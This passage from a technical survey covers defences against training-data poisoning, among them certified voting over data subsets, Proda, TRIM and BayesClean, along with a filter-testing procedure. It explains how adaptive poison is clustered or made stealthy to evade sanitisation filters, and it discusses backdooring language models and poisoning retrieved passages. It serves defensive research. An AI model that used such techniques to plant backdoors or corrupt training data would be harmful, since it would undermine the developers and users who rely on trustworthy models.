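On MNIST, using 2.5 times as many models cut the lead by a factor of 2.2, so the certificate rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, using five times as many models cut the lead by a factor of nine, and both the certificate and the accuracy fell. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong on more than half the test images, so there is no median certificate. The traffic sign dataset has 43 classes, so splitting it among 100 models leaves each model with about nine images per class.

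The best number of subsets, T, also depends on how many poisoned examples the defender expects, because no certificate can cover more than T/2 of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, by Ruoxin Chen and colleagues, gives certified accuracies for 50 and 100 models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Insertions or deletions | CIFAR-10, T = 50 | CIFAR-10, T = 100 | Fashion-MNIST, T = 50 | Fashion-MNIST, T = 100 |
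|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.64% | 53.96% | 86.35% | 85.54% |
| 10 | 47.05% | 45.71% | 82.46% | 83.16% |

On the clothing images, 100 models do slightly worse than 50 against five changes and slightly better against ten. On CIFAR-10, the smaller ensemble is still ahead at ten changes, but its lead shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.3. A defender should therefore choose an attack size first and then compare values of T at that size, because the median certificate alone can lead to the wrong choice.

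Training T models takes less than T times the computation of training one on the full dataset, because the parts don't overlap and one pass through all of them handles each example only once. The total still rises with T because every model has some fixed overhead, though the models can train in parallel. The larger burden comes after training, when the defender has to store T models and run every input through all of them, which means 3,000 network runs to classify one digit.

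### Random bags have two settings

In the random bagging of Jia and colleagues, the defender chooses the bag size m and the number of models T separately. The bag size sets the trade between accuracy and robustness. Even a unanimous vote can't be certified once the required lead, 2δ, reaches 100%, which happens at about

$$r\approx\frac{0.69\,N}{m}$$

altered examples. For 50,000 training images the limit is about 69 with bags of 500 and 345 with bags of 100.

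The number of models affects only how precisely the defender can estimate the vote. In the earlier example of a 60% to 24% vote, exact vote shares certified the prediction against nine altered examples, while estimates from 1,000 models certified it against six. Training 10,000 models would raise that only to eight.

Bags can also take more computation to train on than separate parts. A thousand bags of 500 examples contain 500,000 draws in total, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

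### Letting the subsets overlap

Finite aggregation, a 2022 extension of deep partition aggregation, keeps the fixed hash but lets the subsets overlap. The defender chooses q, splits the data into T × q small parts, and trains T × q models. A second fixed rule assigns each part to q of the models. Each model trains on about q parts, which is still about N/T examples, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/T of the models.

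Overlapping subsets help by limiting the attacker's choice of targets. With separate parts, an attacker can send every poisoned example to a model that votes for the winner A, narrowing its lead over the runner-up B by two votes each time. With overlapping subsets, a poisoned example reaches a fixed group of q models, some of which probably already vote for B or another class. If the votes are 60% for A, 24% for B and 16% for others, corrupting a typical group narrows the gap by 2 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.16 = 1.36 votes per model instead of 2. The attacker will pick the most damaging groups, so the defender must calculate the damage from poisoning each small part and add up the largest values.

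*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports that its method raises the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, depending on the attack size. The method requires q times as many models, so with T = 50 and q = 16 the defender trains and runs 800 networks instead of 50.

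### A second vote between the top two

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar improvement without training more models. An ordinary vote ignores how a model scores the two leading classes if it scores some other class highest. A run-off adds a second round between the two classes with the most votes, and each model votes for the one it scores higher.

In the earlier vote, A won by 30 to 12 over B, and the result was certified against up to nine insertions when ties go to A. If the other eight models all chose C, and seven of them prefer A to B, A wins the second round 37 to 13, and B would need more than 12 insertions to overturn that result.

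The defender also has to rule out attacks on the first round. Both B and C must overtake A to keep it out of the second round, which takes 14 insertions and leaves A with 16 votes and the others with 17 each. An attacker might also try to replace B with C as A's opponent, but if A would beat C by 40 to 10, this would take more than 15 insertions. The certificate is the smallest of these limits, here 12.

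Rezaei and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of up to 3 to 4 percentage points when they add the run-off to deep partition aggregation or finite aggregation. The run-off needs the least extra computation of these improvements because it uses only class scores that the models already compute.

### Attacks on many predictions at once

In deep partition aggregation, the number of subsets T and their size m can't be chosen independently, because T subsets of m examples must add up to the N training examples. Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging, which removes that restriction. One hash function splits the data into N/m subsets, and if the defender wants more models, a second hash function splits the same data again. For example, to train three models on three examples each from a dataset of six, the defender takes two subsets from the first hash and one from the second. An inserted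 example joins at most one subset per hash.

Ordinary random draws have no such limit. If 50 subsets each take 1,000 of 50,000 images, an image is in one subset on average, but by chance about 20 images are in six and two or three are in seven. An attacker who knows the draws and alters five of these can reach more than half the models. Chen and colleagues accordingly found that fixed random subsets certified nothing on CIFAR-10 at this point. Hashed subsets certified 47.05% of the images against ten changes, or five altered images. (Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying the average over all possible draws, not one particular set of models.)

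If no example is in more than Γ subsets, an attacker must alter more than T/(2Γ) examples to affect half the models. The paper has N instead of T here, evidently by mistake.

Choosing the number of subsets T and their size m separately turned out to be of limited use. Certified robustness was highest where T × m = N, the setting that deep partition aggregation already imposes. On a tabular dataset of bank customers, doubling the number of models from 20 to 40 without shrinking the subsets left the results roughly unchanged, because each inserted example was then used to train two models.

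The paper's more important contribution is a collective certificate, which computes how many predictions a single attack could change and so avoids the pessimism of ordinary certified accuracy. The defender records how every model votes on every test input, and a solver searches for the set of models whose corruption would overturn the most predictions within the attacker's budget. For hashed subsets, the solver searches over models instead of training examples, which makes the search much smaller, but the problem is still NP-hard.

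Chen and colleagues therefore leave out the predictions that the budget can't overturn, split the remaining ones into batches and solve each batch separately. Adding up the batches is safe but pessimistic, since it allows different poison for each batch. Even so, it beat solving everything at once, because the solver had a limit of two seconds per test image and couldn't finish the full problem. With 50 models and ten changes on CIFAR-10, the three methods gave these results:

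| Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each image separately | 47.05% |
| All images together, within the time limit | 48.48% |
| Images in batches | 51.13% |

The four-point improvement needs no extra training, only up to 20,000 seconds of solver time for 10,000 images. But a collective certificate doesn't identify which predictions would withstand poisoning. It is useful to a company that wants to know its worst-case overall accuracy, but not to a doctor with one patient's result.

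### The lethal dose conjecture

The results so far depend on how few examples a model can learn from. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) based their lethal dose conjecture on this number. The conjecture states that if accurate prediction requires s clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/s poisoned ones, whatever the defence.

Voting can tolerate on the order of N/s poisoned examples, where N is the size of the training set and s is the number of examples a model needs to learn the task. Splitting the data into N/s parts gives each model just enough to learn from. If nearly all of the models are then right, the attacker has to corrupt about half of them to change the vote.

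An example with a rare feature shows why no defence could do much better. Suppose one patient in 100 has a gene variant that changes the right dose of a drug, so a training set needs roughly 100 records to include one example. A data set of 5,700 patients contains about 57 people with the variant. If an attacker adds 57 records of such people with the opposite dose, the data support both doses equally well, and no algorithm can tell from the data which is right. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only in several simplified cases, and "on the order of" omits a constant factor that could matter in practice.

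The conjecture suggests that defenders should work on models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues report that changing only the data augmentation (the random crops and other alterations that help a model learn from a small training set) doubled the certified robustness of deep partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

Pretrained features can do far more. In the version of Levine and Feizi's method for flipped labels, all the models share one network that has learned from the images without their labels:

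| T on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate (flipped labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

Using twenty times as many models lowers accuracy by less than two points with the shared features, compared with more than 25 points without them. With 50 and 250 models, the median certificates are at or just below the highest possible values, 25 and 125.

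A downloaded pretrained network can give the same benefit against inserted images, provided that nobody has poisoned it.

### What this means for language models

The certified counts above are for classifiers of images and tables. Applying the same arithmetic to language models shows where voting could be practical.

Voting among models trained on separate subsets is not practical for pretraining. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To certify even one prediction against that many, the winning output must lead by about 500 votes, so the defender needs at least 500 models. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, those tokens come to about 520 million each, which at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters.

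Fine-tuning is a better candidate, because all the models can start from the same pretrained one. With 10,000 examples split into 100 parts, each model learns from 100 examples, and a unanimous vote is safe against up to 50 insertions, or 0.5% of the data. The defender could train a small set of extra weights for each part instead of 100 complete models, but would still have to run the model 100 times for each vote. The certificate would not cover poison in the pretraining data.

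Free text raises another difficulty because there is no short list of classes to vote on. The models could vote on each token in turn. The whole answer is then certain to stay the same only if the winning token stays the same in every vote, so the answer's certificate is the smallest among its tokens' certificates. In a 500-token answer, a single vote of 21 to 20 between two synonyms would reduce the answer's certificate to zero.

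Preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, fits the voting scheme more easily. Models trained on separate parts of this data could vote on which of two new answers is better, and the result of each vote would have an ordinary certificate. But if the developer trains a language model on thousands of these results, one changed result could alter that model, so the individual certificates don't protect its behaviour.

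A related method protects systems that look up documents before answering. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. For some questions, they can prove that a small number of malicious passages won't change the result. If ten passages each have one vote, each malicious passage that replaces a genuine one changes one vote, so a simple majority could withstand at most four. The guarantee covers only the documents the system retrieves, not its training data.

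### Using small models to clean the data

A defender who doesn't have enough compute to run T models on every input can use them once, to filter the training data, and then train a single model on the remainder. This gives up the certificate, but the final model takes no more compute to run than any other single model.

In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) applied this approach to software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the software learns to accept it. They divided the traffic into short periods and trained a "micro-model" on each. Each micro-model then labeled every item of training traffic as normal or abnormal, and the defender removed the items that enough micro-models labeled abnormal.

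Training one micro-model on each time period works when normal traffic recurs but an attack is brief. If an attack appears in 3 of 25 periods, the other 22 micro-models are trained without it and will probably reject it. If the attacker repeats it in every period, all 25 learn to accept it. Cretu and colleagues suggest comparing models from different networks, since an attacker may have poisoned the training data at one site but not at the others. Rare legitimate traffic, such as a yearly backup, may also be removed, because most of the micro-models were trained without it.

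### Proda

Proda applies the idea to regression. Jialin Wen and colleagues designed it to replace TRIM, which can get stuck if its first fit includes poison. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, describe these steps:

1. Draw many small groups of training points at random.
2. Fit a regression to each group.
3. For each fit, keep the n points closest to it, out of all N.
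4. Refit to those n points and record the mean squared error.
5. Keep the set of points with the lowest error.

In the earlier example with clean points (1,1) to (4,4) and two poisoned points at (4,0), TRIM failed when it started from all six points. Proda could use groups of one point. Any clean point gives the correct slope of 1, and the four points closest to that line are the clean ones, with an error of zero. A poisoned point leads to a slope of 0.135 and a larger error, so Proda rejects that fit. It succeeds if at least one group is clean.

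If the poisoning rate is p/N and a group has c points, the chance that it contains no poison is about

$$\left(1-\frac{p}{N}\right)^{c}$$

At a poisoning rate of 10%, a group of 10 examples is clean about 35% of the time. Wen and colleagues draw enough groups that the chance of having no clean group is at most 1 in 100,000. The table shows how many groups that takes.

| Points per group | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
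|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 27 | 102 |
| 21 | 7 | 100 | 1,243 |
| 50 | 13 | 2,229 | about 807,000 |
| 168 | 57 | about 560 million | about 2 × 10^17 |

The second and last rows show the smallest possible group sizes for 20 features and for the 167 features of the Warfarin data. The minimum is often too small for a good fit. Wen and colleagues found that results became stable when the group size approached the square of the number of features, which would be 400 points for 20 features. Proda is therefore practical only with a few features or very little poison. Wen and colleagues tested it with three to eight features from each data set.

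They describe Proda's running time as logarithmic and TRIM's worst case as exponential. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the group size, and TRIM's worst case didn't occur in their tests. At a 20% poisoning rate they count 21 rounds for TRIM on average, compared with 37 groups of six points for Proda, or 806,646 groups of 50. The times they list are these counts multiplied by a millisecond, not measurements. (The text gives a speed a million times faster, which doesn't match the tables.)

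#### When the assumed rate is wrong

Proda needs the poisoning rate to set how many groups to draw and how many points to keep. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20% if the rate is unknown. They tested this assumption with groups of 70 points and their own attack, which produces larger errors than the 2018 attack. The table gives the mean squared error of LASSO regression after Proda.

| Data set | Error on clean data | True rate | Proda, assuming 10% | Proda, assuming 20% |
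|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| House prices | 0.030 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 4% | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 20% | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.003 if the true rate is known; 0.001 assuming 20% |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 20% | 0.104 | 0.003 |

Underestimating the poisoning rate increases the error. When 20% of the data was poisoned and the assumed rate was 10%, the error was two to three times that of the clean data, but still below the errors of 0.094 to 0.14 without a defense.

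The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence that assuming too high a rate is safe. Wen and colleagues measured the error on the points that Proda kept, and a method that discards the worst-fitting points will always look good on the rest. An error far below that of the clean data may mean that Proda dropped records of patients or houses that were hard to predict. Müller and colleagues tested TRIM on separate data and found that overestimating the rate increased the error, which may also be true of Proda.

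Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later tested Proda on separate data with linear regression. In most cases it did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones, much like TRIM and SEVER. They suspect that enough poison shifts the model so far that the clean points have the larger errors. Starting from a clean group avoids that shift at first, but Proda still selects among the final fits by their error, so it can end up with a poisoned fit if the poison lies close enough to the clean data.

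## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Most of the experiments described so far used attacks that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows the filter can look for poison that passes it and still damages the model. If such poison exists, the filter worked in earlier tests only because the attackers had no reason to make their data look ordinary.

### A limit on the damage when the filter is fixed

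A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated a limit on the damage any attack could do. They combined the class-centre filter with the slab filter, which measures distance only along the line between the two centres. They first assumed that the defender knows the true class centres. No defender does in practice, but this assumption makes the filter a fixed rule that poison can't change.

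Let F be the set of examples that the filter accepts, ℓ the loss on one example, and α = p/n the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. For any model θ, define

$$U(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(D_{tr},\theta)+\alpha\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The first term is the average loss on the clean data. The second is the most that the poison can add, which happens when every poisoned example is a copy of the example that θ fits worst among those the filter accepts. The learner picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total loss can't be higher than U(θ) for any θ. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone can't be higher than U(θ) either.

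Suppose a model θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data, and its highest loss on any example the filter accepts is 0.10. With α = 0.3, U is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08. No poison that passes the filter can push the trained model's average loss on the clean data above 0.08. The θ with the smallest U gives the tightest limit.

The limit applies to new inputs only if the training set is large enough for training and test losses to be close. It also assumes that the clean examples the filter removes have little effect on the model, and that the learner finds the model with the lowest loss. The last assumption is reasonable for an SVM but not for a neural network. The calculation also requires the clean data, so it can be used to compare filters at the design stage but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

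The same calculation produces an attack. It repeatedly finds the example with the highest loss among those the filter accepts, then adjusts the model to fit it better. The examples it finds are the poison. On two image data sets, this attack came very close to the limit on damage, so no other attack could have done much more. Flipping labels and ordinary gradient ascent did less damage, and a defender who tested only those two would have overrated the filter.

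### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may include the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues compared this case, for SVMs, with one where the defender knows the true centres. Dogfish is a set of dog and fish photographs, and IMDB is a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

| Data set | Class centres | α | Test error without poison | Test error with poison |
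|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |

The 4% figures are for the attacks they tried. The calculated limits are 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish.

With estimated centres, the attack on the digits puts nearly all its poison in one place, and so in one class. If each class has 100 clean examples, α = 30% means 60 poisoned ones, which make up 60/160 = 37.5% of that class and move its centre 37.5% of the way towards them. This breaks the assumption that poison doesn't affect what counts as normal. The line between the two centres turns, so the slab filter measures distance in the wrong direction and accepts points it would otherwise have rejected.

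An attacker who adds only a little poison can't move the centre far. At α = 3%, poison placed in one class moves it by less than 6% of the distance. Both image data sets remained safe up to about 5%, but the reviews were vulnerable at 3% even though the defender knew the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful review close enough to the centre to pass the filter.

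### Poison that passes five filters

The same three researchers then asked whether a single attack could get past several kinds of filter with little poison. They posted the resulting paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, in 2018, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2022. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the number of clean points, or 2.9% of the combined training set. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of points in each class.

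| Filter | Which examples it drops | Why the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned examples are each other's neighbours |
| Spectral | Those outside the main directions in which the data lies | Enough poison in one direction makes it a main direction |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | That model has learned to fit the poison |
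| Class centre | Those far from their class centre | The poison stays within the permitted distance |
| Slab | Those far from their centre along the line between the centres | The poison stays within the permitted distance |

The first two filters assume that poisoned examples are isolated, which is true of random errors but not of examples that an attacker has placed together. Concentrating the poison also helps the attacker against the loss filter, because a model that fits one copy fits them all, which reduces the training loss more than fitting a single isolated example would. The last two filters depend on averages that 3% poison barely changes. Against those, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples that stay within the filter's threshold.

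Koh and colleagues prove that grouping the poison needn't make it less effective. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, an attacker who can produce a model with poison scattered over many places can produce the same model with the same amount of poison in two places, one for each class. The proof requires a fixed filter whose accepted region is convex, meaning that any point between two accepted points is also accepted. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't stop such an attack, because slightly different copies work nearly as well.

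They tested three attacks. The influence attack is a form of gradient ascent, like the 2018 attack on regression. In the other two, the attacker first chooses a model that makes many test errors but still fits the training data fairly well, then looks for poison that leads the defender to learn it. The table shows the test error against whichever of the five filters worked best.

| Data set | Poisoned examples | Error without poison | Influence attack | KKT attack | Min-max attack |
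|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam emails | 124 | 3% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 750 | 12% | Too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The attacker defeats the loss filter by choosing the bad model in advance. The attacker then knows roughly which model the defender will end up with and can pick poison that this model fits well. An earlier version of the min-max attack without this step reached only 10.0% on the spam data, because the filter caught its high-loss poison. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters.

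Some of the damage on the spam data comes from the filters' settings. About 30% of the clean emails are spam, and the influence attack puts about 70% of its poison, or 87 emails, into that class. The filters remove 5% of each class, which is about 66 emails from the poisoned spam class, so even a perfect ranking would have left some poison in. A defender who trims each class separately has to allow for an attacker who concentrates the poison in the smallest class.

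The attacks did less damage on the image data. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on the MNIST 1s and 7s, as the earlier limits suggested. But on all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

Koh and colleagues did not test a LID filter, but one that suspects only high scores would probably keep such tight clusters.

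### What the attacker had to know

These attackers had the clean training data, the test data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the rules of all five filters, but they didn't know which filter the defender would use. Koh and colleagues argue that defenders should assume attackers know this much, because a defense shouldn't rely on secrecy. They also measured how much less effective the attacks on the spam data were when some of this knowledge was wrong.

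In one test, the defender penalised large weights ten times less than the attacker expected. With the class-centre filter, the error caused by the influence attack fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused 22% error. In two other tests, the defender either stopped training after one pass through the data or used a different loss function. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now removed much of the damage. Poison that one model fits well may have a high loss under a slightly different model, so the attacker's uncertainty helps a loss filter more than it helps the others. An attacker can respond by choosing poison with a lower loss than necessary.

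A heavier penalty on large weights can increase or reduce the damage from poisoning, so a defender who hopes to limit the influence of every example this way has to measure the effect on their own model. For the spam classifier, the error under attack with the class-centre filter generally rose with the penalty, because the less flexible model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data. Weerasinghe and colleagues found the opposite in nonlinear regression. Their attack became weaker as the penalty made the model more nearly linear, which kept it from fitting a few bad points.

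### An attack that trades damage for stealth

An attacker who doesn't know the filter can still guess that it will look for large errors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues build their 2026 attack on regression around that guess. The attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, and chooses poison to maximise

$$\text{damage weight}\times\text{damage}-(1-\text{damage weight})\times\text{detectability}$$

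The damage weight runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at 0.1 mostly about not being noticed. A point has zero detectability if it lies exactly one standard deviation above or below the line fitted to the clean data. If clean residuals follow a bell curve, about 32% of clean points lie further from the line, so even a defender who had the clean model would have to discard all of those before reaching such a point. This breaks TRIM's assumption that the model fits poison worse than clean data.

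The four data sets were loans (3,361 training examples), heart disease (1,599), Boston house prices (253) and the energy use of household appliances (9,868). Poisoned examples replaced up to 45% of the training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM, SEVER, which looks for outlying gradients, and Huber regression, and measured each by its defence gain:

$$\text{defence gain}=\frac{\text{error without the defence}-\text{error with it}}{\text{error without the defence}}$$

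A negative gain means the defender would have done better with no defence. With a damage weight of 0.1, the gain was negative for most of the defences. With a damage weight of 1, where the poison is easiest to detect, some defences helped at poisoning rates below about 15% but did harm at higher ones. Huber regression did badly on every data set except appliances. When the model was a small neural network instead of a linear regression, most defences again performed poorly, and on the loans data set they did worse than with linear regression.

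According to the appendix, the defences that need to know how many points to drop always dropped 40%, whatever the true poisoning rate. At a rate of 5%, that means discarding clean examples equal to at least 35% of the training set. A stealthy attack also does less damage to an undefended model, so a defence has less to repair, and losing clean data can easily do more harm than removing the poison does good. The negative gains at a damage weight of 0.1 therefore partly reflect overtrimming, though they would still apply to a defender who trimmed 40% as a precaution.

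### Why knowing the exact count didn't save TRIM

In a separate synthetic example with one feature, TRIM began to miss some poisoned points above a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it received the true number of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the model shifts as it does with Proda, so that clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones.

A small calculation shows how this can happen well below 50%. Suppose every clean point is at x = 1 with a response of 0, every poisoned point is at x = L with a response of 10, and the model is y = θx. Working out the least-squares fit to all the points shows that the poisoned points have the smaller residuals once

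$$\frac{p}{N}>\frac{1}{1+L}$$

The attacker needs half the data if the poison is no further out than the clean data (L = 1), and a quarter if it is three times as far out.

| Poisoning rate, L = 3 | Fitted slope | Residual of clean points | Residual of poisoned points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.06 |

At 20%, a trim that starts from this fit removes the poison. At 30%, it removes clean points first, even when the number of points to remove is set correctly. Noise in real clean data makes some clean residuals larger, which lowers the threshold further.

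### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't need an assumed rate. BayesClean uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each point a predicted response μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. It works in three steps:

1. Fit the Bayesian regression to all the data, including the poison, and estimate the amount of noise from the data.
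2. Compute μ and σ for every point.
3. Keep the points whose responses are close to μ, measured in units of σ. Flag the next band for inspection, and reject the rest.

When poison conflicts with the clean data, the estimated noise and σ both increase. This widens the accepted band, so the filter doesn't throw out a fixed number of clean points just because their errors rank highest. In the synthetic example, it still removed the poison at a rate of 30%.

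On the real data, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them at rates above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. It also helped protect the neural networks, although it is based on a linear model. Its main rival, DUTI, starts from a small set of trusted examples and did well except on the Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples.

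The comparison favours BayesClean in two ways. TRIM, SEVER and Proda all used the 40% setting, which is far too high when little of the data is poisoned. Proda also drew groups of only five points, too few to determine a regression with the 13 to 88 features in these data sets.

In the experiments, BayesClean also rejected the points it flagged and kept only those in a band within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If clean responses follow a bell curve around the prediction, this rule discards about 62% of them even when there is no attack. Linear regression on thousands of similar records may still work after such a loss, but the filter would remove patients with unusual responses first. The band is also centred on the prediction of a model that the poison has already influenced. The attacker in these tests didn't know about BayesClean, and the filter has not been tested against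 an attacker who aims for the inside of the band.

(Anyone implementing it should compare the distance |y − μ| with a multiple of σ. The printed rule compares |y| with |μ + cσ|, where c is the chosen multiple. With μ = 5, σ = 1 and c = 0.5, it would accept a response of −5.)

### Attacking a LID score

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested their defense, BIG-LID, against an attacker who knows that it reduces the weight of influential examples with a high LID. This attacker maximized the validation error minus a multiple of the poison's total LID, trying to do damage while keeping its LID low. With 10% of the data poisoned, the model's squared error rose by less than 1% on all three data sets, compared with 7% to 29% under the ordinary attack.

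They attribute the attack's failure to the search for nearest neighbours, which has no gradient to follow. The attacker improves the poison in small steps, each in the direction that seems best for the current neighbours. But moving a point changes its neighbours, so the steps don't lead to the lowest LID the attacker could reach.

This explanation covers only one method of searching for poison and leaves open whether harmful poison with a low LID exists. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) in support, but that paper's conclusion is much less reassuring. It studies inputs that an attacker manipulates after training, and it examines several defences, including a LID-based detector of such inputs. Its general argument is that a defence that only blocks the attacker's gradients looks strong until someone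 attacks it in another way.

The results of the BIG-LID test support the same conclusion. Setting the multiple of LID to zero turns the adaptive attack into the ordinary one, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as much damage as the ordinary attack against the same defence. The 7% to 29% figures match those for an undefended model, so they don't provide that comparison. A rise of under 1% could mean that BIG-LID worked, or that the LID term made the poison too weak to harm any model.

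An attacker can also lower LID without gradients, by placing poisoned examples close together. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping doesn't weaken the attack on two-class linear classifiers, but the proof doesn't cover nonlinear regression, where grouping might weaken it a lot. The result for manipulated inputs may not hold for poisoning either. The figure of under 1% comes from BIG-LID's own developers. Before relying on BIG-LID, a defender should look for an independent repeat of the test with grouped poison.

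### Votes within and beyond the certified count

With subset voting, knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker who stays within the certified number of poisoned examples, because the proof holds for the worst possible poison. To succeed, the attacker has to exceed that number or poison something the certificate doesn't cover, such as a shared pretrained network.

The outcome also depends on how much poison it takes to switch a model's vote. In the earlier vote of 30 to 12, an attacker must switch at least ten models from the winner to the runner-up. If each switch took 20 poisoned examples instead of the one the certificate assumes, the attacker would need to insert 200. The number of examples needed per switch depends on the learner and the attack, and a defender can estimate it by gradually adding poison to a few of the subsets and recording when their models' votes change.

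An attacker who knows the votes and doesn't mind which prediction changes can pick one with a narrow margin. The average number of insertions needed to change a prediction can therefore be much higher than the number this attacker needs.

### A test procedure

These results suggest an order for testing a filter before putting it into service:

1. Fix what the attacker knows and how much they can add. The strongest reasonable attacker knows the training data, the learner, and the filter with its settings. State the budget as a number of examples and as a poisoning rate, since 30% of the clean count is only 23% of the total. Say whether the attacker controls labels, features or both, and whether all the poison can go into one class.

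2. Train a model with no defence, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. If the attack hardly raises the undefended model's error, it can't show whether the filter works.

3. Run the filter on clean data. The resulting rise in error is what the defender pays for as long as nobody attacks. Measure it for each class or patient group as well as overall.

4. Vary the assumed poisoning rate. Try values below and above the true one, including cases where there is no poison at all. TRIM's error rose on either side of the correct rate, and a single cautious setting such as 40% can make a filter look useless at low rates.

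5. Shuffle the data before every run. TRIM's published results depended on the clean rows coming first. Repeat the test with different random splits and starting points, and report the worst result along with the average. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged over ten splits, but an attacker may need only one bad one.

6. Attack the score that the filter actually uses. Put the score into the attacker's objective, and also try poison that doesn't depend on gradients, such as groups of near-copies. If this adaptive attack does less damage than the ordinary one, the search has failed and the test isn't finished. For a fixed filter and a learner such as an SVM, compute the limit of Steinhardt and colleagues too. A large gap between the limit and the best attack leaves room for a stronger attack.

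7. Report the damage as well as the detection rate. Give the error on a clean test set for the model trained without poison, the undefended model and the defended model. If these are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, the defence gain is 50%, but the error is still twice what it would have been without the attack. For a backdoor, add the share of triggered inputs that the model still misclassifies.
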